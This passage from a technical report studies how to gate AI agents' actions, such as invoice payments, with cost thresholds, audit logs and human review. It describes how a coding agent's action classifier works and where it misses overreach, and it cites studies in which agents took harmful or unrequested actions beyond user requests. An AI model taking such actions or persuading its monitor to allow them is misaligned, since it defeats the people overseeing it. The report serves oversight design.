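Sending a proposal back is useful if the model learns exactly what was wrong. According to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters failed to register errors in their own reasoning as they made them, but could repair an error once something outside the model had located and flagged it. The gate's message should therefore name the claim and the evidence against it, as in "the invoice is for 4,800 euros, but the payment is for 8,400", instead of only asking the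 model to be more careful.

Each extra attempt also gives a faulty draft another chance to pass the gate. If the gate misses 10% of faulty drafts and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of three faulty drafts about 27% of the time. The model may also learn to satisfy the gate without fixing the problem, for example by changing "the account is verified" to "the account appears to be in order". The software should check every revision from scratch and treat a vaguer version of a claim as the same claim.

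The pseudocode allows three attempts, the first draft and two revisions. The execution layer for coding agents described earlier also allows three attempts for the same target. No strong evidence supports that exact number. The limit should apply to the underlying goal, so that the agent can't reset the count by rewording its request. The gate can also escalate sooner if a revision fails for the same reason as the previous draft, since another attempt is unlikely to help.

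The search for evidence needs a limit too. The pseudocode calls only for checks that the agent hasn't already run, but this limits the search only if someone lists in advance which checks count for each claim. Otherwise, the agent can always think of another search.

### What the log must contain

Months later, an auditor may ask why the company paid the invoice or why it paid late. Since the record will have changed by then, the log has to preserve what the gate had to go on at the time:

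- the exact proposal, including any earlier drafts that the gate rejected
- the claims that the software extracted and the claims that the rules required
- the state of each claim, with the versions of the documents behind it
- the checks that ran, their results and any that failed
- the versions of the rules, the detectors and the models
- the outcome, the time and the name of anyone who approved or refused the action

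He and Yu's design stores much of this for every statement in a reply, along with whether the gate passed, qualified or removed it. For many items it keeps only a digest, a short code calculated from the content. A digest can verify that a document is unaltered but can't restore a deleted one, so the originals need to be kept as long as the log. He and Yu point out that this structure doesn't by itself prevent tampering. The agent shouldn't have permission to write to the log directly.

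A company can check whether the log is complete by feeding a sample of old entries back into the version of the decision rule in force at the time. The rule uses only the recorded states and counts, so it should return the same outcome as it did originally. If it doesn't, either the decision depended on something missing from the log or someone has changed an entry. Rerunning the language models is a separate test, because their answers can vary even when nothing is missing.

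## Setting the threshold for acting, asking or withholding

Once the agent has run its own checks, the decision table escalates every payment that still has an open claim, whether the amount is 20 euros or 4,800. This wastes money when a reviewer's time costs more than the likely loss. A company that can roughly estimate the cost of an error and of a review can calculate how likely an action must be to be right before the agent may take it without review.

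### The two-way rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for an agent that can either act or escalate. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *L* the cost of a review. They assume that right actions cost nothing and that the reviewer always decides correctly. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and escalating costs *L*. Escalating costs less when *L* < (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

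Suppose a wrong payment loses the full 4,800 euros and a colleague's check costs 24 euros. *L*/*W* is 0.5%, so the agent should pay without asking only if the payment is at least 99.5% likely to be right. For a 96-euro purchase with the same review cost, the threshold is 75%. For a 20-euro refund, the review costs more than the worst possible loss, so escalating never saves money.

They also prove that a steady bias in the agent's confidence raises costs, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. An agent that overstates its chances of success by 10 percentage points and applies the 75% threshold starts acting when its true chance is only 65%. At that point, acting on the 96-euro purchase loses 33.60 euros on average, while the review costs 24 euros.

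The rule is over fifty years old. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of classifiers that may decline to answer to two papers from 1970, one by Chow and one by Hellman. In the general form of Chow's rule, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, and the classifier should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − *c*. Setting *c* to *L*/*W* gives the rule for agents.

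The gate can use the rule without an exact probability, as long as its estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, then 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated.

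### Adding a third choice and a fallible reviewer

Real reviewers miss errors, and a gate can also withhold a payment without asking anyone. The extension below, which is this report's own calculation, accounts for both. Let *e* be the probability of error (1 − *p*) and *r* the share of errors the reviewer catches. Assume the reviewer never rejects correct work, a caught error costs nothing beyond the review, and withholding costs a fixed amount *B* for the delay and extra work.

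| Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act | *eW* |
| Review | *L* + *e*(1 − *r*)*W* |
| Withhold | *B* |

Review is cheaper than acting when *e* > *L*/(*rW*), and cheaper than withholding when *e* < (*B* − *L*)/((1 − *r*)*W*). With *W* = 100, *L* = 2 and *B* = 15, the thresholds depend on the reviewer as follows:

| Errors the reviewer catches | Act if confidence is above | Review between | Withhold below |
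|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 0% and 98% | Never |
| 80% | 97.5% | 35% and 97.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 96% | 74% and 96% | 74% |
| 13.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% and 85.3% | 85.0% |

The first row is the two-way rule. The last row uses a low catch rate, which the next section explains. At that rate, review is the cheapest choice only in a narrow band, where it saves at most 0.04 per payment. In general, review is worth using only if *r* is greater than *L*/*B*, which is 13.3% here.

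The gate lets more payments through unreviewed when the reviewer is worse. At 90% confidence, acting without review costs 10 on average, while using a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors costs 10.64 in total. With a reviewer who catches 80%, the total would be 4. So a company with weak reviewers has more to gain from improving the review than from adjusting its thresholds.

The thresholds also depend on the simplifying assumptions. If withholding a wrong payment costs nothing, so that *B* applies only to false blocks, the lower threshold at *r* = 0.8 rises from 35% to about 63%, and at *r* = 0.136 review is never the cheapest choice. If the 80% reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of correct payments, at a cost of 15 each, the upper threshold falls from 97.5% to 96.6%.

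The formula changes when the helper redoes the task instead of reviewing the agent's answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a stronger model that redoes the task and is right with probability *q*, whether or not the first attempt was right. In the notation used here, the expected loss from handing over is *L* + (1 − *q*)*W*, so an agent that has finished its own attempt should hand over when *p* < *q* − *L*/*W*. With *q* = 0.8, the threshold is 78%, compared with 97.5% for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors. It is much lower because a helper who redoes the task can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Earlier in a task, waiting can also be better than handing over, since the next step may bring evidence that makes the handover unnecessary.

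### Errors with different costs

A single *W* treats all errors alike, but paying a stranger is worse than paying for a cancelled order, since the supplier can send the money back. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, handles such differences for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. His method uses the theory of three-way decisions, which derives the regions for accepting, deferring and rejecting from a table of losses. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) illustrates the theory with credit approval. Derner's table has three actions and four kinds of instruction:

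| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The software multiplies each action's losses by the probabilities of the four kinds of instruction, adds up the results and chooses the action with the lowest total. The robot therefore executes an instruction only if the probability that it is clear exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability that it is ambiguous, 2 times the probability that it is infeasible and 18 times the probability that it is unsafe. The 18 is the difference between the loss from executing an unsafe instruction and the loss from asking about it. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the chance that it is unsafe is 5% (0.95 is more than 18 × 0.05 = 0.90), but asks when the chance is 6% (0.94 is less than 18 × 0.06 = 1.08).

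A payment gate could use a similar table, with separate losses for paying the wrong account, paying the wrong amount and paying for a cancelled order. It could then stop a payment over a small doubt about the account but allow one despite an equal doubt about the order.

### What models do when they choose for themselves

A company could let the model decide when to escalate instead of applying the rule in code. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas, served as a side test.

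Each model made a prediction, then received it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. In the main runs, the prompt included an accuracy signal, such as a note that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers compared signals to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table gives the ratio of *W* to *L* that would justify that threshold under the two-way rule.

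| Model | Implied threshold | Ratio of error cost to review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. These estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to escalation rates that didn't always fall as accuracy rose. The prompts stated no costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a very cautious agent to a very bold one without changing its instructions. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

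To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case its confidence ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The measure is indirect, since a model may also escalate more without a signal because it has less information.

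The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the decision that the rule prescribes:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

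Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason at length. Even with the best combination, more than one in eight decisions were wrong.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked much better. The training examples showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. On new cases, the model followed the rule 98.3% to 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Without a signal, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the rule about 84% of the time. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy mattered most, that fell to between 48% and 68%. Training taught the model the arithmetic, which a gate can do in one line of code, but not how to predict when it was likely to be wrong.

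Other tests of stated penalties mostly had similar results. Some use scoring rules that imply a confidence threshold. In one rule from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining scores zero, so answering is better than declining only when the model is more than 85% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties made it better to decline most of them. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), scores in that study improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that frontier models largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt, though training with a penalty changed how often models declined.

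Derner's results are more favourable to prompting. He tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. His gate combines ten sampled classifications of each instruction with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. He fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions, then left it unchanged for all the tests. The table gives the average loss per instruction, using his table of losses:

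| Method | Household | New robot settings | Smart-home navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt without the losses | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Outside the household tests, the gate beat the prompt with stated losses by a statistically significant margin in only two of the six set-ups. It also needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and it used labelled examples. With the gate, none of the set-ups executed any of the 142 unsafe instructions. But the gate asked more questions. On the household tests, it executed 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt without losses. For a reasoning model and modest stakes, stating the losses in the prompt may be good enough. For payments, a calculation in code is safer, because it applies the same threshold after the company changes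 models.

### From a recorded state to an error rate

The rule needs a probability of error, but the record contains states such as "contradictory". A company can connect the two by going back over logged proposals, establishing which were wrong, and calculating the share of errors for each state. The following figures are invented, and the decisions use the same costs as before:

| State of the weakest claim | Proposals | Wrong | Error rate | Decision if *r* = 0.8 | Decision if *r* = 0.136 |
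|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Supported, but out of date | 200 | 12 | 6% | Review | Act |
| Unknown | 150 | 45 | 30% | Review | Withhold |
| Contradictory | 40 | 28 | 70% | Withhold | Withhold |

With only 40 contradictory cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. That range includes 65%, the rate above which withholding has a lower average loss than review. The uncertainty matters little here, because the average loss from review is 14 at a 60% error rate and 16 at 70%, compared with 15 for withholding. Small samples are more dangerous for states that let the agent act alone. Fifty cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, and it takes about 120 error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 2.5% limit for acting.

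The log can also be misleading. If the gate withholds every contradictory payment, the company may never find out which ones were correct, so it should investigate a random sample of them. It should also investigate a random sample of the payments that went out, because some errors never lead to a complaint. If the checkers miss some errors, the calculated error rates will be too low.

A state's error rate also depends on the claim and the setting. Conflicts about delivery dates may often be harmless, while conflicts about bank accounts may often mean fraud, so they need separate rates if there are enough cases. In Derner's tests, one error rate didn't carry over from household instructions to new robot settings. When all ten samples from Gemma without reasoning classified an instruction as clear, the classification was wrong in 38 of 199 household cases (19%) but right in all 42 cases in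 the new settings. A simpler gate that used only the ten votes and was calibrated on household data asked a question every time, and in the new settings it did worse than a plain prompt.

Even when a state is well calibrated, its error rate is little guide to cases unlike those in the log. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish declining because a case is ambiguous from declining because it is too different from the training examples. A payment gate needs to do both. "Supported" may have a 1% error rate for domestic suppliers, but that is no reason to trust it for the company's first payment in a foreign currency.

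### Estimating the costs

The review cost is the easiest to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly rate, then uses held-out cases to choose the threshold. Giving reviewers less to check can lower the cost. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted the scores of scientific papers from an AI's ratings and human judgements on selected aspects. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects gave nearly the same accuracy as on all ten. A language model had extracted these judgements from existing reviews, so the study didn't measure how much time reviewers would save. For an invoice, an agent could similarly ask a colleague only whether the order was cancelled, instead of sending the whole file.

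The loss from an error is harder to estimate, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) warns that it is usually unknown in practice, but a range may be enough. If *r* is 0.8 and *W* is between 50 and 500, the error rate above which review is better than acting is between 5% (for *W* = 50) and 0.5% (for *W* = 500). Proposals with a 6% error rate should be reviewed in either case, and only those between the two limits require a better estimate of *W*. Derner's gate was also fairly insensitive to the loss assigned to executing an unsafe instruction. When he varied that loss from 5 to 100, the gate's average loss in the new settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091.

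### When to use a fixed prohibition instead

For very large or irreversible harm, the rule requires more certainty than anyone can establish. If an error costs 1,000,000 and a review costs 2, the agent may act alone under the two-way rule only if the error rate is below 2 in a million. Showing this would take about 1.5 million logged cases without an error. An average cost also means little to a company that a single loss would bankrupt. Forbidding the agent to take such an action alone is more honest than making up a probability that happens to allow it.

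The same applies if nobody can justify a numerical estimate of the harm, as with the release of someone's medical records, or if the law requires a second signature, which a low error rate doesn't replace.

The agent also needs fixed limits to guard against fraud, because fraudsters can adapt to the threshold. If they learn that the agent pays invoices under 500 euros without review, they will send invoices for 490, and the error rate from last year's log will no longer apply. A rule such as "no payment to an unverified account" doesn't depend on that rate.

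A narrow prohibition may add little to the average cost. If 1% of payments involve a change of bank account and holding up each of those payments costs 15, the average cost is 0.15 per payment. Derner also tried a cap that forbids execution whenever the estimated probability that an instruction is unsafe exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the expected losses. The cap raised the gate's average loss by at most 0.004 per instruction. The gate should check such prohibitions first and apply the cost rule only to the remaining actions.

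## Making human review work

The 13.6% catch rate in the previous section comes from an experiment with more than a thousand people. Whether a colleague reviewing the payment for order 17 would do better probably depends on what they see, how many requests came before this one, and whether they know something that the record lacks.

### What people and software can each add

A colleague who verified the supplier's account but left no note can settle in seconds an unknown claim that no search of the files could settle. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for keeping people involved mainly because they know things the model hasn't been told. Users' requests leave out context and preferences that even a perfect model can't recover. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve individual actions.

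A human reviewer can also be held accountable for the decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes stopping an action, which software can do, from holding an organisation accountable for it. If 4,800 euros goes to a stranger, the auditors will want to know who approved the payment and why. But according to the paper, a reviewer is no real control if the evidence on the screen is wrong or the request arrives too late.

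Automatic blocking takes seconds at most and applies the same rule to every payment, however many there are. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. But automatic blocking also repeats its mistakes. If the gate misreads one supplier's invoices, it will keep misreading them, whereas a clerk might notice the problem on the third.

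### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two directly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "auto mode" replaces most requests for approval with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

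The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The reported overlaps allow a full breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Letting them overrule the classifier could have made things worse, because 800 of the 937 blocked commands would have gone through if they had decided as they did in the test. People would presumably look harder at a command that software had already flagged, but the figures are a good reason not to put a plain "approve" button after every automatic block.

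Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed level, so the testers' decline fits approval fatigue.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is unsurprising. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, which may mean that they read plans more closely, or that many of the plans weren't what they wanted. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

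Anthropic ran the study on its own product to support a change it wanted to make, so I would give more weight to a replication by someone else.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side stopped. That number matters because stopping every command would also stop all the dangerous ones.

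Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How the classifier decides

An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the arrangement:

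1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter blocks an action, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. A denial goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block.
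5. After three denials in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and calls a person.

The second check removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through:

| | False blocks (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real cases of overreach) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A payment gate could make the same mistake by treating "pay the March invoices" as permission to use a new bank account. A false block usually causes only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way.

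The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile text. The classifier therefore judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It wouldn't see the ledger or the supplier's email, so it couldn't detect that they contradict each other about order 17. The 89% figure doesn't measure how well a gate handles contradictory claims. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

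### What other studies found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this bias to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. It is a position paper that reviews earlier work, but three recent experiments tested reviewers of agents directly.

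In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks provided, so they had to find the defect themselves. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers found more defects, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users.

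Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. That group stopped 53.9%, so fewer requests didn't visibly make people more careful. The session took about 11 minutes, though, which left little time for fatigue. Some participants may also have welcomed the unrequested actions, since 30 of the 34 in the first group approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

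In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests on one of four screens. The table puts their results with the worst and best screens next to the other studies:

| Study | How common the errors were | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
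| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain request | Half of all requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | Half of all requests | 76% |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people did worst where errors were rarest. Errors are also rare in a normal payment queue, so a company should measure its own catch rate rather than assume 60% or 76%.

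People's accounts of their own habits support this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing several answers. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Their actual habits may well be worse than they reported.

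### Attention as a limited supply

If reviewing uses up a person's attention, each unnecessary request makes the next review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every error up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching an error falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the minimum at the 65th review.

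Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a language model had scored for risk. Escalating too few let dangerous actions through unreviewed, while escalating too many wore the reviewer out:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
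| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan stresses, this result is about a model. No people took part, and the result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect score Turan gives a fresh reviewer. The percentages in the table are therefore no guide to staffing. The useful part is the reasoning that a company should account for the attention a request uses up, even if the request takes only seconds.

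### Which cases should reach a person

A case should go to someone who can add information, authority or judgement that the software lacks. Risk alone is a poor criterion, because a reviewer who has nothing but the agent's summary can only guess.

| Case | What a person can add | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory after the agent's own checks | Knowledge of the order, or a call to the supplier | The buyer who placed the order |
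| Unknown, and no check is available | An unrecorded fact | Whoever would have done the work |
| Blocked by a missing approval | Authority | The manager who can approve it |
| Blocked by an outage | A repair | Technical staff |
| Refuted | Usually nothing at first | The agent, then a person if its revisions fail |
| Breaks a fixed prohibition | Nothing | Nobody, unless someone contests the rule |

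Hossain and colleagues also suggest sending unknown cases to a reviewer and telling the reviewer what information is missing, instead of silently blocking them. Their own gate blocked unknown cases, and when the researchers removed part of the activity log the gate relied on, agents completed only 76.7% of their legitimate tasks.

Rules that users write in advance reduce the number of cases needing a person only if they allow or forbid an action outright. Yan tested such rules with a third group, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them. This group stopped fewer of those actions than people who approved everything one at a time. Yan had recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, which weakens the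 comparison.

### What the review screen should show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Typically the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user couldn't tell what would happen.

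One of Hossain and colleagues' examples shows why a single request isn't enough. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a file called "report.csv" to that auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. The four screens gave reviewers increasing help with such cases:

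| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the evidence at all. The fullest screen may have added little beyond the second-fullest. The adjusted difference between them was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The best screen also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen.

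That screen followed four principles. It quoted the user's original instruction, showed the exact action that would run, stated the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and linked each statement to its evidence. For order 17, the screen could begin with the instruction to pay the invoice, the amount and the account number, then put the conflict side by side:

| | Ledger | Supplier's email |
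|---|---|---|
| Status of order 17 | Open | Cancelled on 3 March |
| Date | Last changed on 27 February | Sent on 4 March |
| Source | Purchasing clerk | Supplier's sales office |
| Later confirmation | None | None |

Below the table, the screen should list what is missing ("no record of a bank check") and what approval would cause ("4,800 euros leaves the account today and may be hard to recover"). Both sides of the conflict need equal space and a link to the original document. A summary written by the agent could hide the conflict or favour one side, so software should fill in the table from the record.

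It is better to show reviewers the agent's recommendation later, because people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues describe this anchoring bias and suggest that reviewers write down their view first. Here, the reviewer could answer "Is order 17 open?" before seeing that the agent proposes to pay.

### What the reviewer can choose

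Two buttons are too few, because "no" can mean several things. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach, and making clear whether an action can be undone. A payment screen could offer five choices:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Approve this payment | The gate releases it once, for this amount and account |
| Reject this payment | The agent may propose something else |
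| Rule out payment for now | The agent may not propose any payment for order 17 until someone lifts the ban |
| Ask for evidence | The agent runs a named check and returns with the result |
| Pass it on | The case goes to a named colleague |

The last two options give an unsure reviewer a better choice than guessing. An approval should lapse if the amount or account changes, since the reviewer approved only what was on the screen.

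The form should also ask the reviewer for relevant facts that are missing from the record. An answer such as "I called the supplier on 5 March and the cancellation was for another order" provides new evidence that the software can store under the reviewer's name and use again, whereas "Looks fine" provides none.

Software shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. If the software offers to stop asking after 40 approvals in a row, reviewers who no longer read the requests will be the most likely to accept.

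### Queues and missing answers

Waiting times rise sharply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. Suppose a review takes four minutes on average, review times vary widely and requests arrive at random. With 12 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 16 minutes. With 14 an hour, the average wait is 56 minutes. The extra requests also put pressure on the reviewer to hurry.

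The review queue should put urgent and costly cases first and combine requests that depend on the same question. If six payments depend on one disputed bank account, a reviewer should resolve the dispute once.

A reviewer's silence shouldn't count as approval. When Claude Code runs with no user present, it can't ask a person after repeated denials, so the software ends the run. A payment system can instead send a reminder, pass the request to a deputy after a set time, and withhold the payment if the deputy doesn't answer either. A late approval still needs the usual fresh check of the record before the payment goes out.

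Withholding a response can cause harm. If an unpaid premium would end the company's insurance at midnight, the review request needs an earlier deadline and a reviewer on call. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing financial agents by how independently they work and who takes over when they can't continue. For the most independent agents, software has to move the system into a safe state defined and tested in advance. Choosing that state for each kind of payment is much easier when no deadline is close.

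### Checking that reviewers still read

A log full of approvals doesn't show that anyone read the requests. Hsu and colleagues propose that a company's claim about how independently its agent works should fail if the approval logs show that reviewers accept requests reflexively. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove they do, because most of a good agent's requests should be approved.

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, as Anthropic's experiment did. A planted payment must be impossible to execute, and the error should resemble real ones, because catching an obvious error, such as an invoice for nine million euros, shows only that the reviewer is paying minimal attention. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

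Catching a planted error may also make reviewers more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Review time is another signal. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into the repair rather than closer reading. Still, if complicated payments take no longer to approve than simple ones, something is probably wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for this, for a falling rate of disagreement, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. Asking reviewers how sure they are is less useful, given how confident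 the programmers were about defects they had missed.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to measurements. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait before clicking. It makes sense to use the results to change the work first, by sending reviewers fewer requests, giving them breaks, rotating them or training them. Nobody should review a payment they benefit from or have a daily target for approvals.

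### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. Giving them an approval button without supporting evidence would be a weak way to meet those requirements. Warning reviewers about automation bias may not achieve much either. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence predicted their results no better after they were shown how their first three solutions had done.

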